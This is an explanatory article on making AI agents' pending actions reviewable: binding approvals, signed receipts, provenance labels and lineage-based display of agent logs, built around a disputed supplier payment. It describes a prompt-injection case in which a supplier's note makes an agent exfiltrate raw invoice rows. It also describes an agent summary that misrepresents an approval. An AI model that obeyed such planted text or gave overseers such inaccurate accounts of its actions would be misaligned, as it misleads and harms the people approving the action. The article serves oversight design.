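Binding means that an approval holds only for the action as approved, so a material change voids it. European payment law has applied this rule to online payments for years. Under *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018), the payer's bank must tell the payer the amount and the payee. When the payer confirms, the bank's system generates a code specific to both, and changing either one invalidates the code. The regulation covers bank customers' payments, not internal company approvals such as E88, but under the same rule the extra 6,200 euros alone would have voided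 E88.

Schrock (2026), in *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions*, proposes a signed approval record that would extend binding to any action by an agent. Slightly simplified, it works like this:

1. Software writes the proposed action in a fixed format, with its target and parameters, and computes a hash of the result.
2. The approver's device displays a readable version made from that same data. A separate description, such as one by the agent, is not allowed as the source.
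3. The approver confirms with a fingerprint, face scan or PIN. The device then signs a record that contains the hash, the policy version, the approver's identifier, the system that is to receive the approval, and the period of validity.
4. Before acting, the receiving system recomputes the hash and checks the signature, the approver and the current policy. The result is SATISFIED, REFUSE or INDETERMINATE.
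5. When the action goes ahead, the system marks the approval as used, and it must reject a second attempt to use it.

The second step is the most useful for a display because it prevents a model from paraphrasing the recorded action before the approver sees it. The draft also bars whoever proposed an action from approving it, and requires refusals to be signed too. INDETERMINATE corresponds to an unknown in the comparison. It applies, for example, when the system can't reach the current policy, and the system must not treat it as a pass.

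A receipt's signature shows that a certain key signed it, and the company's directory links that key to a person. It doesn't show that the person understood the payment. The agent may attach a reason of up to 280 characters, which the signature also covers, but this proves only that the text was part of what the approver signed. Schrock states that a receipt "is evidence, not authorization", so another system still has to decide whether to allow the action. If E88 were such a receipt, its signature would remain valid even while the check against E214 returned REFUSE, so a "signed" icon next to the payment would be as misleading as the green mark.

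A failed hash check also doesn't show what changed, since a new account and a corrected date both change the hash completely. Schrock's format keeps the full action beside its hash, so software can still build the field-by-field table.

The draft is a work in progress from a company, EMILIA Protocol, not an adopted standard. Similar formats are appearing elsewhere. HARP, another draft, uses signed decisions to tie an approval or denial to one exact item. For online shopping, UCP's *ap2 mandates* requires the signed record of a purchase to contain the seller's full checkout terms, signed by the seller. An equivalent record for E88 would include the whole first invoice.

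### Which changes are material

A hash treats every change as material. This is safe, but correcting a spelling in the invoice would send the payment back to the department head, and people who get too many prompts tend to approve too much. Under any looser rule, somebody has to decide which changes require a new approval.

Purchasing software has long used lists of fields to determine which changes need a new approval. Microsoft's *Set up a reapproval rule for purchase orders*, an archived guide to one of its older business products, describes how an administrator selects these fields. Changes to other fields are approved automatically, and the guide gives the supplier's confirmed delivery date as an example of a routine change. Deltek's *Configure Sales Order Entry Settings Screen FAQ* gives a fixed list for sales orders, which includes the due date. Oracle's *Understanding Field Constants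 for Approval Processing* describes switches for individual fields. These lists suit particular kinds of order, and a list made for one can easily omit what matters in another. If a payment rule covered only the supplier and the amount, an agent could redirect the original 42,000 euros to the account ending 771 without a new approval.

Even the European rule on payments is not entirely clear here, because it refers to the payee, not the account number. The EU's planned Payment Services Regulation would add a related check by having payment firms compare the payee's name with the account number for more types of transfer. The Council adopted its position on 29 October 2026 and the European Parliament still has to vote, according to Legal 500's *EU PSD3/PSR* (2026).

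An unchanged total can hide changes too. SAP's *Purchase order goes into unexpected re-approval* describes an order with two items of 100 dollars each. The user changed the items but kept the total at 200 dollars, and was surprised when the software required a new approval. By contrast, under a literal reading of the European rule for a batch of payments, moving money from one payee to another within the batch would leave the code valid, because the code is specific to the total and the named payees. The better choice depends on whether the approver agreed to a budget or to a list of items, which is another reason to store what the approval screen displayed.

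The size and direction of a change are harder to settle. The European Banking Federation, an industry group, asked regulators to accept card payments somewhat above the confirmed amount if the customer had agreed that the price might change. It gave the example of groceries whose final price is known only when the shop weighs them, perhaps at four in the morning. The federation argued that a second confirmation would then delay or lose the order and add no security. The European Banking Authority rejected the proposal. When the exact amount isn't known in advance, the final amount can be at or below the agreed one, but the bank must decline a higher amount unless the customer confirms it. When the exact amount is known in advance, the final amount must be the same.

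The federation is right that a second confirmation can be a nuisance, but an approver can get the same flexibility by setting a maximum at the start. The department head could have approved "up to 43,000 euros for this invoice". Someone with authority then chooses the tolerance before the new invoice arrives, so the agent doesn't have to judge what is reasonable. Software should also measure every change from the approved amount, not from the latest version. Otherwise, under a 5% tolerance, three successive rises of 4.9% would take 42,000 euros to about 48,480 without a new approval.

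Some changes are material because they weaken later checks. PegasusAI Studio's agents must always ask before writing elsewhere in the user's home folder, because such a write could alter the agent's own permissions. The European regulation lets banks skip the full confirmation for payments to payees on a customer's trusted list, but requires it when the customer changes the list. The new default account at E214 is a similar change because it redirects future payments, so it needs its own approval even if someone approves the 48,200 euros.

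### Expiry, reuse and withdrawal

An approval can match in every field and still no longer be valid. Tsipursky suggests a permission for one narrow action might last five minutes, and Schrock's example lasts fifteen. Such short periods suit a person who is watching the agent work. E88 has to last longer because the invoice isn't due until the end of the month, and by then the invoice, the account or the approver's authority may change. Software should therefore repeat the comparison when the officer presses "release", using the values that will go to the bank.

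A reused approval is easy to miss because nothing looks wrong. If the agent had created two drafts of 42,000 euros to the account ending 204, each would match E88 in every field. After the first payment, the second draft should show "approval already used".

A withdrawal comes after the approval, so the original record can't contain it. Software has to check for one when the officer decides, and a receipt checked offline can't show whether the approval is still in force. If the lookup fails, the row should read "withdrawal status unknown", not "none found", so that the officer can phone the department head before releasing the money.

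## Separating recorded fact from model inference

The comparison of E88 with E214 uses only recorded fields and fixed rules. The payment screen will usually also contain sentences that the model wrote, because the officer wants to know what the differences mean. Labels can keep the two apart:

| Label | Example | What would make it false | Who can assign it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded event | The department head approved 42,000 euros (E88) | It did not happen, or the recorder stored the wrong details | Software |
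| Verbatim quotation | "Price increases above 5% require the buyer's prior written consent" | The stored contract does not contain these words | Software |
| Calculation | 48,200 is 14.8% more than 42,000 | A wrong input or wrong arithmetic | Software |
| Paraphrase | Large price increases need the buyer's consent | The source means something else, or has a condition that the paraphrase drops | A model or a person |
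| Inference | The supplier needed consent for this increase | The conclusion is wrong, even if every premise is right | A model or a person |
| Assumption | Both invoices cover the same goods | The goods differ | A model or a person |
| Evidence gap | E197 found no written consent in the two places searched | The search failed, or the record does contain a consent | Software for an empty search; otherwise a model or a person |

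Software can assign the first three labels without interpreting any text, because they depend only on whether the text came from the recorder, the copying routine or a formula. All other text starts with the label "written by AI". The model can narrow this to paraphrase, inference or assumption, but it can't choose any of the first three labels. If the model writes "The department head approved this payment" and tags it as a recorded event, the software ignores the tag.

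Evidence gaps are divided into two kinds because the log records a search that found nothing but has no entry for a search that nobody ran. Software can detect a missing search only if someone has listed in advance what evidence a payment needs.

### "Recorded" does not mean "true"

"Recorded" is a better label than "fact" because it means that an event occurred, or that a source contains certain words or figures, not that the source is right. For example, an interface can safely label "The revised invoice names the account ending 771" as recorded, but "The supplier's account ends in 771" is an inference.

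Language models can blur the distinction between recorded fact and inference. When asked whether a user believed a claim, models tended to check whether the claim was true, according to *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts* (2026). With a fixed template such as "The invoice names...", the interface doesn't have to rely on the model to separate the two.

A paraphrase can mislead even when its source is real. Wang and colleagues use the term "attributable hallucination" for content drawn from a source that does not support it. The paraphrase of clause 7.2 as "moderate price increases" is close to this.

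### Source information and judgements in US intelligence

US intelligence agencies faced a similar problem with reports written by people. According to the National Intelligence University, several of their estimates, including the October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes, expressed confidence without explaining it. After that estimate and the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress required evaluations of analysts' work. Intelligence Community Directive (ICD) 203 put this requirement into practice in 2007. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies, issued the current version, *Analytic Standards*, in 2015.

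Under ICD 203, analysts should distinguish clearly between the information they used and their own assumptions and judgements. The directive defines an assumption as a supposition that frames or supports an argument, and a judgement as a conclusion based on information, analysis and assumptions. When an argument depends on an assumption, or an assumption fills an important gap in the information, the analyst should state it and explain what follows if it is wrong. Where appropriate, the analyst should also name signs that would change the judgement.

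The payment example relies on such an assumption. Clause 7.2 covers price increases, so it applies only if both invoices are for the same goods. The total could also rise by 14.8% if the supplier delivered more goods at the old price. Under ICD 203, an analyst would have to state this assumption, but the agent's summary omits it.

ICD 206, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, covers the sources themselves. Several of its rules would carry over to a payment screen:

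- An analyst must cite a source wherever the text names it or a specific part of the analysis depends on it.
- The citation should point to the most original suitable source, which for the payment means the contract and not the agent's notes on it.
- Background reading goes in a separate, optional list, which analysts may not use merely to show how widely they looked.
- A source descriptor notes what affects a source's credibility, such as its age, its motives or possible deception.
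- If a source may change or disappear, the agency must keep a record of it for at least a year.

For the revised invoice, a descriptor could read, "Issued after the approval; names a different account from the first invoice." The officer needs to see this even if the agent has already noted it. *What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) tested 13 models on scenarios with conflicting sources. The models were almost equally good at recognising the more reliable source, but some nearly ignored reliability in their judgements while others reversed their choice because of it.

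The agencies' rules are also starting to cover AI. According to Pangea Research, a related 2024 standard sets out how analysts should document their use of AI tools in open-source work.

ICD 203 sets no fixed labels and leaves the analyst to make the distinction in prose. Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman, in *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*, point out that the directive rests on three assumptions: that people can apply its standards consistently, that the standards capture good reasoning, and that good reasoning leads to more accurate judgements. The software behind an AI interface can separate recorded text from generated text the same way every time, but it can't separate paraphrase from inference with the same consistency.

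### How TRACER ties sentences to tool results

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *TRACER*, trained a model to name the source of each sentence as it writes. The model answers questions about images with the help of seven tools, including text recognition, web search and a calculator. One question asks when a manufacturer shown in a photograph first entered motorcycle racing. The method works like this:

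1. Each tool call gets an identifier, such as `GoogleSearch_3`.
2. The model writes its answer one sentence at a time. With each sentence it names a tool call, gives the supporting text from that call's result, and chooses a relation between the two.
3. A format check confirms that every sentence has at least one such entry.
4. Three further checks test each entry. The tool call must exist, the supporting text must come from its result, and the relation must fit.

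There are three relations, and they do not match the seven labels exactly:

| TRACER relation | What the sentence does | Closest label in the seven-part scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Quotation | Repeats explicit information with little change | Paraphrase, unless the wording is identical |
| Compression | Shortens a longer result without adding reasoning | Paraphrase |
| Inference | Combines, compares or calculates from results | Inference or calculation |

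"Quotation" is the risky label to display, because the model wrote the sentence and may have changed the wording. *GenProve* (2026), an earlier text-only method, also allows "small rewrites" under that label. In TRACER, the supporting text should match the tool result exactly, so that text, not the model's sentence, belongs in quotation marks.

Yu and colleagues first trained the model on examples, then used reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and training favours those with a higher reward. The reward was

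$$R = R_{\text{answer}} \times R_{\text{trace}} \times (1 + 0.5\,R_{\text{cite}})$$

$R_{\text{answer}}$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. $R_{\text{trace}}$ is 1 only if every entry passes every check, so one bad entry reduces the reward to zero. $R_{\text{cite}}$ is the share of tool calls that the answer validly cites. A correct, traceable answer that cites two of five calls earns 1.2.

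The last term reduces pointless tool use, but it could cause trouble in a payment system, where a search for duplicate invoices is worth running even if it finds nothing. Such an empty search lowers the reward unless the agent mentions it in the answer.

These are the results on 2,550 test questions:

| | Trained on examples | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Correct final answers | 73.56% | 78.23% |
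| Answers whose entries all passed | 77.53% | 93.61% |
| F1 against the reference entries | 70.70% | 90.52% |

Many more answers passed the checks than were correct. If both percentages cover the whole test set, at least 15% of the answers were fully traceable and still wrong. Tracing a sentence to a tool result doesn't help if the tool misread the photograph or the model drew the wrong conclusion from an accurate result.

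The 93.61% figure also depends on another model, Gemini-2.5-Pro, which judged all three properties of each entry. Ordinary software could check whether a tool call exists and whether a text result contains the supporting words, leaving only the relation for the model to judge. A model also wrote the reference entries, which automated checks then filtered. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that errors by the judge may have affected the data and the scores. They also state that an entry doesn't prove the model used the cited evidence internally.

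TRACER requires every sentence to have a source, so it cannot mark an assumption such as "Both invoices cover the same goods" as unsourced. The model would have to omit the sentence or attach something to it, perhaps a line from one of the invoices labelled as an inference. A payment display needs to let a statement be marked "no source".

### People and models disagree about the labels

TRACER took its relations from *TROVE* (Zhu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), in which annotators traced sentences in existing summaries and answers back to their sources. The annotators' agreement on the type of relation, measured by kappa (1 is perfect agreement), ranged from 0.49 to 0.62, depending on the language and the number of documents. They agreed more about which sentences were the sources (0.60 to 0.74). The annotators were reviewing labels that GPT-4o had suggested, so annotators working without suggestions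 might have agreed less.

Even when software narrowed down the possible source sentences first, GPT-4o labelled only 299 of 672 inferences correctly and mislabelled 311 as compressions. This error is worse for a decision-maker than the reverse, because a conclusion labelled as a summary looks closer to its source than it is. TROVE also has a category for other relations, such as contradiction, and GPT-4o found only 7 of the 28 cases. Newer models may do better, but the disagreement among people suggests that the categories are part of the difficulty.

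Simple rules also do badly. In *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)*, Ozturk and Aydiner (2026) describe a record format for AI answers developed at their own company and report several failures. One test used a word-overlap score to separate sources that did not address a claim from sources that contradicted it. The AUROC was 0.008, where 0.5 is chance, so the score almost always ranked the two the wrong way round, presumably because a contradiction repeats most of the claim's words. For example, "The contract requires consent" and "The contract does not require consent" are nearly identical by that measure.

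A separate contradiction detector from the same study caught 52 of 59 contradictions in constructed examples but did much worse on real answers from a model. Of the real answers, its main version flagged 33 of 59 invented ones and 46 of 137 clean ones, so most of the answers it flagged were clean. Comparing the constructed examples with the real answers is a little unfair because an invented answer need not contradict any source.

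A single sentence often needs more than one label. For example, in "The supplier corrected its bank details after the approval", the change of account is in the record, but "corrected" implies that the old account was wrong and that the supplier made the change. TROVE allows a sentence to have different relations to its different sources, but this doesn't show which words go beyond those sources. Putting one claim on each line solves this problem. Until someone splits a mixed sentence, all of it should be labeled "inference", because readers may otherwise mistake the inferred part for recorded fact.

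### Showing confidence and assumptions

An agent might write, "I am highly confident that the supplier probably changed banks." This mixes the likelihood of the event ("probably") with confidence in the basis for the judgement ("highly confident"). ICD 203 forbids putting the two in the same sentence. It also gives likelihood words fixed ranges, such as 55–80% for "likely" and 80–95% for "very likely". A clearer version would be, "The supplier has probably changed banks. Confidence is low because the only evidence is the invoice requesting the change."

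Fixed ranges make the wording consistent but do not make a model's estimate accurate. Cautious wording is also not good evidence of real doubt. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) distinguished hedging phrases that show genuine uncertainty from those that are merely performed, and found the performed kind about twice as often in model-written text as in text by human experts or non-experts.

Ozturk and Aydiner store the model's stated confidence, a score based on the evidence, and the difference between them as separate values. A stated confidence of 0.9 and an evidence score of 0.4 give a gap of 0.5. When software can't compute a score, the record must give a reason and must not substitute zero. That rule is worth adopting, but the evidence score depends on the quality of the measures used to compute it, which can be very poor, as the word-overlap result shows.

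For the payment, a reason would help the officer more than a number. "Only source: the revised invoice" could prompt the officer to phone the supplier on a number from an older document, a check that "confidence 62%" would not suggest. The interface should likewise show what would happen if an assumption were wrong. Listing every assumption would bury the important ones, because the agent also assumes that the calendar is right and that "EUR" means euros. A good filter is ICD 203's test of whether the conclusion depends on the assumption or the assumption fills an important gap.

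### Few labels or many

One reason to use few labels is that people disagree about the finer ones. Another is that an officer has limited time and may not remember how a paraphrase differs from an inference. The three labels "from the record", "written by AI" and "not found" are easier to learn. Software can assign the first two based on where the text came from, and the third when a search completes and returns nothing.

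Separate labels for paraphrases, calculations and assumptions would show the officer what to check. The officer needs to check a paraphrase against its source and a calculation's inputs, and may need to make a phone call to check an assumption. If all three are labelled only "written by AI", the officer could mistake the assumption about the goods for a summary of the invoices.

A long list of labels can also mix different questions, as the KLM scheme does. Its six labels are speculative, contested, outdated, stable, probable and uncertain. Software tests their rules in a fixed order and stops at the first match, so a claim that is both contested and outdated appears only as "contested", even though its age may be what the officer needs to know.

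The best compromise for the payment screen is probably to show three groups and reveal each line's exact label on a click. Assumptions that could change the decision should keep their own visible label.

However many labels an interface uses, readers may assume that a labelled sentence has been verified. Links and phrases such as "research shows" already create this risk in chat systems. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) treats such phrases as signs of verification that can appear without retrievable support. Yu and colleagues also warn that people may trust provenance records too much when the checks behind them are imperfect. A green tick next to clause 7.2 would leave the officer to guess what had been checked. The label "Text matches the stored contract" is longer, but it identifies the check without implying that the clause applies.

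### Relabelling and rewriting the agent's summary

The agent's summary was, "Approved by the department head; the increase is in line with the contract." Each half combines something from the record with something the agent added:

| Part of the summary | Content | Label | Result of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Approved by the department head" | The department head gave an approval | Recorded event | E88, for 42,000 euros to the account ending 204 |
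| | That approval covers this payment | Inference | False: the amount and account differ |
| "the increase" | The total rose by 6,200 euros | Calculation | Correct: 14.8% |
| | The price of the same goods rose | Assumption | Not checked |
| "is in line with the contract" | The contract permits the increase | Inference | Unsupported: clause 7.2 requires consent, and E197 found none |

The last inference is unsupported but not proven false, because the agent could not search the department head's mailbox. A rewrite that declared the payment a breach of contract would replace one overconfident sentence with another. The officer could instead see this:

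```
FROM THE RECORD
Approved:     42,000.00 euros, account ending 204           E88
Proposed:     48,200.00 euros, account ending 771           E214
Difference:   6,200.00 euros more (14.8%); new account      calculated
              E88 does not cover this payment.
Contract:     "Price increases above 5% require the
              buyer's prior written consent"                clause 7.2

NOT FOUND
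Consent:      Written consent to the increase               E197
Searched:     procurement mailbox, contract archive
Not searched: department head's mailbox (no access)

WRITTEN BY AI
Inference:    This increase appears to need written consent.
Assumption:   Both invoices cover the same goods. If the
              second covers more, clause 7.2 may not apply.
```

Only the last block replaces the agent's wording. Software fills in the other two from the audit record, so the quality or absence of the agent's summary doesn't affect them. The model that writes the new text receives the evidence as input, but its output can go only into the last block. The original summary stays in the audit record.

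To check the assumption, the officer can open both invoices and compare the items. If the second invoice covers more goods, the model has to rewrite its inference, but the amounts, the approval and the clause stay as they are. If the officer finds a written consent in the department head's mailbox, software adds it as a new event. E197 stays unchanged because the search it records did return nothing.

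## Reducing a long record to what the decision needs

The display that replaced the agent's summary used six of the 214 events. The example listed those six at the start, but in a real purchasing department, software has to find the right events for every payment.

There are two ways to shorten a record. A model can read the events and write a shorter text (retelling), or software can leave some events as they are and fold the rest into groups that the reader can open (selection and grouping). Only with selection and grouping can software list exactly which events the screen leaves out, because a sentence in a retelling, such as "the increase is in line with the contract", doesn't stand for any particular set of events.

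### Summaries written before the question

Agents already summarize their own records. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text, so an agent on a long task periodically replaces its history with a summary and continues from that, a process called context compaction. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out that the agent writes the summary before it knows what someone will later ask, so it can't fit the summary to the question. Each further round starts from the previous summary, so it can't recover what was already lost and may lose more.

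*KVMem* (2026) describes the loss formally. If C(H) is the compact version of a history H, there can be two histories with

$$H_1 \neq H_2 \quad\text{and}\quad C(H_1) = C(H_2)$$

Suppose an agent checks the correspondence on a price increase for the supplier's signed consent. If its summary reads "Checked the correspondence on the price increase" whether it found the consent or found nothing, someone who has only the summary can't tell which happened.

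Compressing a record seems to drop prohibitions most often. In *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 compressed an agent's memory with a prompt that told it to keep the safety rules. After one round, 53% of the rules remained, and after five, 10% did. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) reports that in real coding sessions, compression dropped instructions about how to work and what not to do six times more often than descriptions of what to build. "Never change a supplier's bank details" is an instruction about what not to do.

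Compaction doesn't change the audit record, but it can affect the agent's final summary, because the agent may write it after E197 has disappeared from its input. A display that software builds when the officer opens the payment avoids this problem. By then, it is clear that the decision is whether the company should send 48,200 euros to the account ending 771.

### Working backwards from the pending action

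In a dependency graph like the ones Wang and colleagues describe, the selection can start at the pending action and work backwards:

1. Take the executed call for the pending action, with its arguments and side effects.
2. Follow the lineage backwards. For each argument, add the event that supplied the value, then the event behind that one, until the chain reaches something from outside, such as an invoice.
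3. Add the rules that apply, including approvals, contract clauses, spending limits and the user's own instructions.
4. Add events that contradict those already selected, and searches that failed or found nothing.
5. Group the remaining events and show how many there are.
6. Attach to every line the numbers of the events behind it, so that one click opens them.

For the payment, the steps find these events:

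| Step | Events | Connection to the payment |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Pending action | E214 | The payment itself |
| 2. Lineage | E140, E12 | The amount and account come from the revised invoice, which replaces the first one |
| 3. Rules | E31, E88 | Clause 7.2 covers price increases, and the approval names the same supplier |
| 4. Contrary or missing evidence | E197 | The search for the consent that clause 7.2 requires found nothing |
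| 5. Grouping | The other 208 | No connection found |

Tracing lineage alone finds only three of the six. It misses the approval, the contract and the failed search because they supplied no value to the payment form, yet they contain the main reasons to hold the payment. A display limited to lineage would accurately show the officer where the figure of 48,200 euros came from but give no reason to question the payment.

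Steps 3 and 4 are also harder to automate. Software can match an approval to a payment, but it can't easily determine which of a contract's clauses apply. A model can suggest clause numbers but may miss one. Empty searches are hard to judge because finding nothing is sometimes good news, as with a search for duplicate invoices. The safest rule is to show every empty search that mentions the supplier or the invoice, unless the company has listed the evidence that a payment needs or the agent's request includes the purpose of the search.

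Kim, Miao and Liu (2026), in *LEDGER*, apply a similar idea to an agent's conclusions. A reviewer starts from a claim in the final report and follows links back to the files, actions and checks behind it. The links have types such as "uses", "produces", "checked by" and "supports". The system has three layers:

- **Trace records** are the messages, tool calls and results. Ordinary software extracts them from the session's transcript and flags any entries it doesn't recognise.
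- **Evidence nodes** each combine closely related records, such as a command and its output.
- **Workflow nodes** combine evidence nodes into phases, such as inspecting the data or validating a result.

A second AI agent chooses most of the groups and all of the links. Kim and colleagues therefore describe the upper two layers as an interpretation, which the trace records don't depend on. They demonstrate the system on two example sessions, a data analysis and a coding task. If the second agent links the wrong test to a claim, the reviewer can find the mistake by opening the records underneath, but there is no link to follow to a failed test that the agent never linked to anything. For the payment, it is safer to let fixed rules choose the events wherever they can.

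### How far to follow the lineage

Logs rarely record what a step relied on. Like Wang and colleagues, Zhao (2026), in *GRADE*, grades each link between steps by the basis for believing it exists. The weakest basis is the assumption that every step used every earlier step. Under that assumption, the lineage of E214 would include all 213 other events, so the selection would not have narrowed them down.

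Even a link recorded in the log shows only that two steps touched the same thing. In one of Zhao's collections of runs, agents read and changed database records, but the log didn't show which earlier reads a change relied on. Zhao linked each important change to all the earlier reads, which gives an upper limit on the reads it relied on.

Checking when events happened removes some false links. *Utilizing Provenance in Reusable Research Objects* (Yuan, Ton That and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a program that stops reading a file before another program writes to it. A path through the graph connects the two programs, but no data can have passed from the second to the first. Similarly, the department head's approval of 2 October can't have been based on an invoice that the supplier issued on 5 October.

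Zhao also tested whether the links help to predict which runs fail. Simple measures of the dependency graph, such as the length of its longest chain, improved on a basic model of run size in three of six collections. But a counterfeit graph, in which each step depended on the same number of earlier steps but on different ones, did about as well. After correction for multiple tests, the real links beat the counterfeit in none of the six collections. Zhao stresses that this result is narrow, and two of the four measures couldn't have changed under the counterfeit. Lineage may still be useful to an officer, who looks at particular links rather than averages. But a graph with many arrows can look informative when it mostly reflects the length of the run.

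For a payment form, the narrowest useful lineage is the source of each argument, which the tool-call display already lists.

### Grouping the remaining events

Researchers were working on shortening provenance records long before AI agents existed. Yuan and colleagues use the example of a program that helps the city of Chicago predict which food inspections will find critical violations. Its developers draw it as 12 nodes and 13 arrows. An automatic recorder, which logs every file and process, produced 146 nodes and 321 arrows for the same work.

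Their first method shortens the record with two rules. The similarity rule merges nodes that have the same type and the same connections. The packing rule folds a minor node into its neighbour, for example a file that only one process touches. A second method groups nodes by their ancestry and number of connections. On three versions of the Chicago program, the average reductions were:

| | Files | Processes | Arrows |
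|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity and packing | 88% | 41% | 87% |
| Ancestry and number of connections | 90% | 91% | 93% |

Readers can undo the grouping. In the largest graph, fully opening any single group took at most four clicks, and opening everything took 45. But the second method also merged two steps that the developers had drawn separately, calculating past violations and calculating a heat map, because their connections had the same pattern.

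Both rules are risky for E197 because neither depends on what the agent searched for. E197's empty result connects only to the search that produced it, so packing would hide it. The search could then merge with others that have the same connections.

#### User views

In a user view, the reader decides which steps matter and software groups the rest. *Zoom\*UserViews* (Biton, Cohen-Boulakia and Davidson, 2007) describes two biologists, Joe and Mary, who examine the same analysis of a protein's function. Both care about checking annotations, aligning sequences and building the evolutionary tree, but only Mary cares about a step that modifies the alignment. The system shows that step and the data passing through it to Mary but hides them from Joe, so the two get different but correct answers when they ask where a result came from.

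A good view has a group for each relevant step, and between those steps it neither loses a path nor adds one. Biton, Davidson and colleagues, in *Optimizing User Views for Workflows*, worked out how many groups this can take. If a workflow consists only of steps in sequence and branches that join again, *k* relevant steps need at most 2*k* − 3 groups. Six relevant steps would need at most nine. For workflows of any shape the limit is

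$$(2^{k-1} - k)^2 + k$$

which is 682 for six steps. That is the worst case and few real records would come near it, but it shows that a tangled record may have no short view that keeps every path correct. A designer then has to choose between a longer display and one with false connections.

False connections are common because a group hides what happens inside it. *Automatic vs Manual Provenance Abstractions* (Alper, Belhajjame and Goble, 2016) shows this with a text-mining workflow. When several steps become one box, every input seems to contribute to every output, even if an input had no effect on a particular output. If a payment screen put all the agent's reading into a single box labelled "reviewed documents", with an arrow to the payment, the contract would appear to support the 48,200 euros.

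Alper and colleagues also compared automatic views of that workflow with one its author had made by hand, which grouped 19 steps into five. The automatic views contained all five groups, some with a few extra. But three of the four views kept none of the data items the author chose to show, and the best kept four, which were half of the items it displayed. The author wanted the cleaned results, whereas the software kept intermediate files with technical packaging around them. This was one workflow and one person's view of it, but the payment display could easily go wrong in the same way. "Read invoice, read contract, found approval, drafted payment" includes the right steps but omits 42,000, 48,200, 204 and 771.

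#### Aggregation by provenance types

Moreau (2015), in *Aggregation by Provenance Types*, groups nodes automatically by their history. At level 0, a node's provenance type is just its kind:

$$\tau_0 \in \{\text{Entity}, \text{Activity}, \text{Agent}\} \quad\text{or a type that the user defines}$$

Each further level adds one step into the past, where the relation is any PROV relation:

$$\tau_{k+1} = \text{relation}(\tau_k)$$

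In the PROV diagram of the payment, the activity "drafting the payment" has these types:

| Level | Provenance types |
|---|---|
| 0 | Activity |
| 1 | used(Entity), wasAssociatedWith(Agent) |
| 2 | used(wasDerivedFrom(Entity)), wasAssociatedWith(actedOnBehalfOf(Agent)) |

Two nodes merge if they have the same types at every level from 0 to *k*. A small *k* gives a short summary that leaves out most of each node's history, and a larger *k* keeps more nodes separate. The summary shows how many original nodes or arrows each merged node or arrow represents. At *k* = 2, the number of entities and activities fell by a factor of 3 to 10 in five of six test graphs. The sixth graph recorded people editing a document, and very few of its nodes had matching histories. The record of an agent's work on an unusual payment may be more like this sixth graph.

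The counts can reveal exceptions. One test graph came from a project where volunteers drew evacuation routes and voted on them. A thin arrow, standing for only a few cases, connected votes on whole sets of routes to the activity of voting on a single route. It came from a special rule that counted a vote against a route as a vote against the set containing it as well. A company with thousands of payments could use thin arrows to find exceptions such as the few drafts that changed a supplier's default account. The counts are less useful within a single payment, where hardly anything repeats.

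The method can also merge things a reader needs to keep apart. In the evacuation project, it combined voting with drawing a route, because both activities used a building and involved a user and a plan. It would do the same to E197, because the types describe only a node's past. A search that found a signed consent and one that found nothing would have the same type if they used the same mailbox. Moreau mentions that types could also include what happened to a node afterwards. A simpler solution is a user-defined type at level 0. If the recorder gives "search with no result" its own type, the method will not merge it with a successful search at any value of *k*.

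### The Cumulative Consent Ledger

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, built and tested an approval screen that selects by lineage. In their main example, which resembles the payment case, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor "summary totals only". Hidden instructions in a supplier's note cause the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The tool is permitted, the recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, but sending the file would break the user's restriction.

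Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation because people can recognise it only by connecting the request to earlier events. A local violation, such as a transfer to a forbidden recipient, is visible in the request itself. Their Cumulative Consent Ledger (CCL) is meant to make both kinds visible.

#### The lineage rule and the verdict

CCL has a monitor that reads recorded events and never the agent's account of them. When the agent writes a new file z′ from inputs z₁ to z_k, the file inherits the ancestry of all of them:

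$$\mathcal{L}_t(z') \supseteq \bigcup_{i=1}^{k} \mathcal{L}_t(z_i)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_t(z)$ is the set of things that z came from, as known at step t. Report.csv therefore keeps "raw invoice rows" in its ancestry even if the agent renames or copies the file. The rule can include too much, because it counts inputs whether or not they ended up in the file. That suits a monitor that checks for forbidden transfers, but a display using the same rule could fill up with documents the agent opened and ignored.

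Before an action *a*, the monitor works out the action's combined effect, written $\Phi(S_t, a)$, from the current state $S_t$. It compares this effect with the user's policy *P* and returns one of three verdicts:

$$
V(P, S_t, a) =
\begin{cases}
U \text{ (unknown)} & \text{if the lineage for } a \text{ is incomplete} \\
B \text{ (violation)} & \text{if } \Phi(S_t, a) \text{ violates } P \\
A \text{ (allowed)} & \text{otherwise}
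\end{cases}
$$

An unknown doesn't count as a pass, just as in the comparison of E88 with E214. But if part of the lineage is missing, the formula, read from the top, returns "unknown" even when the known part already breaks the rule. For the payment, the officer should see the known difference in account numbers even if the origin of the cost centre is missing.

#### Four design principles

| Principle | In the auditor example | For the payment |
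|---|---|---|
| Restate the user's intent | Quotes "summary totals only" | Quote the approval: 42,000 euros, account ending 204 |
| Bind to the exact action | Shows the recorded tool, file and recipient, and checks again if they change | Show 48,200 euros and the account ending 771 from E214 |
| Compose the consequence | States that the file came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor | State that the payment exceeds the approval by 6,200 euros and goes to another account |
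| Keep every claim checkable | Highlights the two events behind the statement and shows gaps as gaps | Link to E88, E140 and E214, and show E197 |

The third principle goes beyond selecting events. A sentence directly above the decision buttons connects the pending action to its history. It describes the effect without calling it a violation, and the reviewer has to judge that effect against the restriction quoted at the top of the screen.

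### Eighty people and 960 decisions

Hossain and colleagues tested the screen with 80 unpaid volunteers recruited through social media. Each volunteer used one of four interfaces (20 per interface) and decided on 12 requests from an agent, for a total of 960 decisions. Half of the requests were benign and half would have broken the user's rules.

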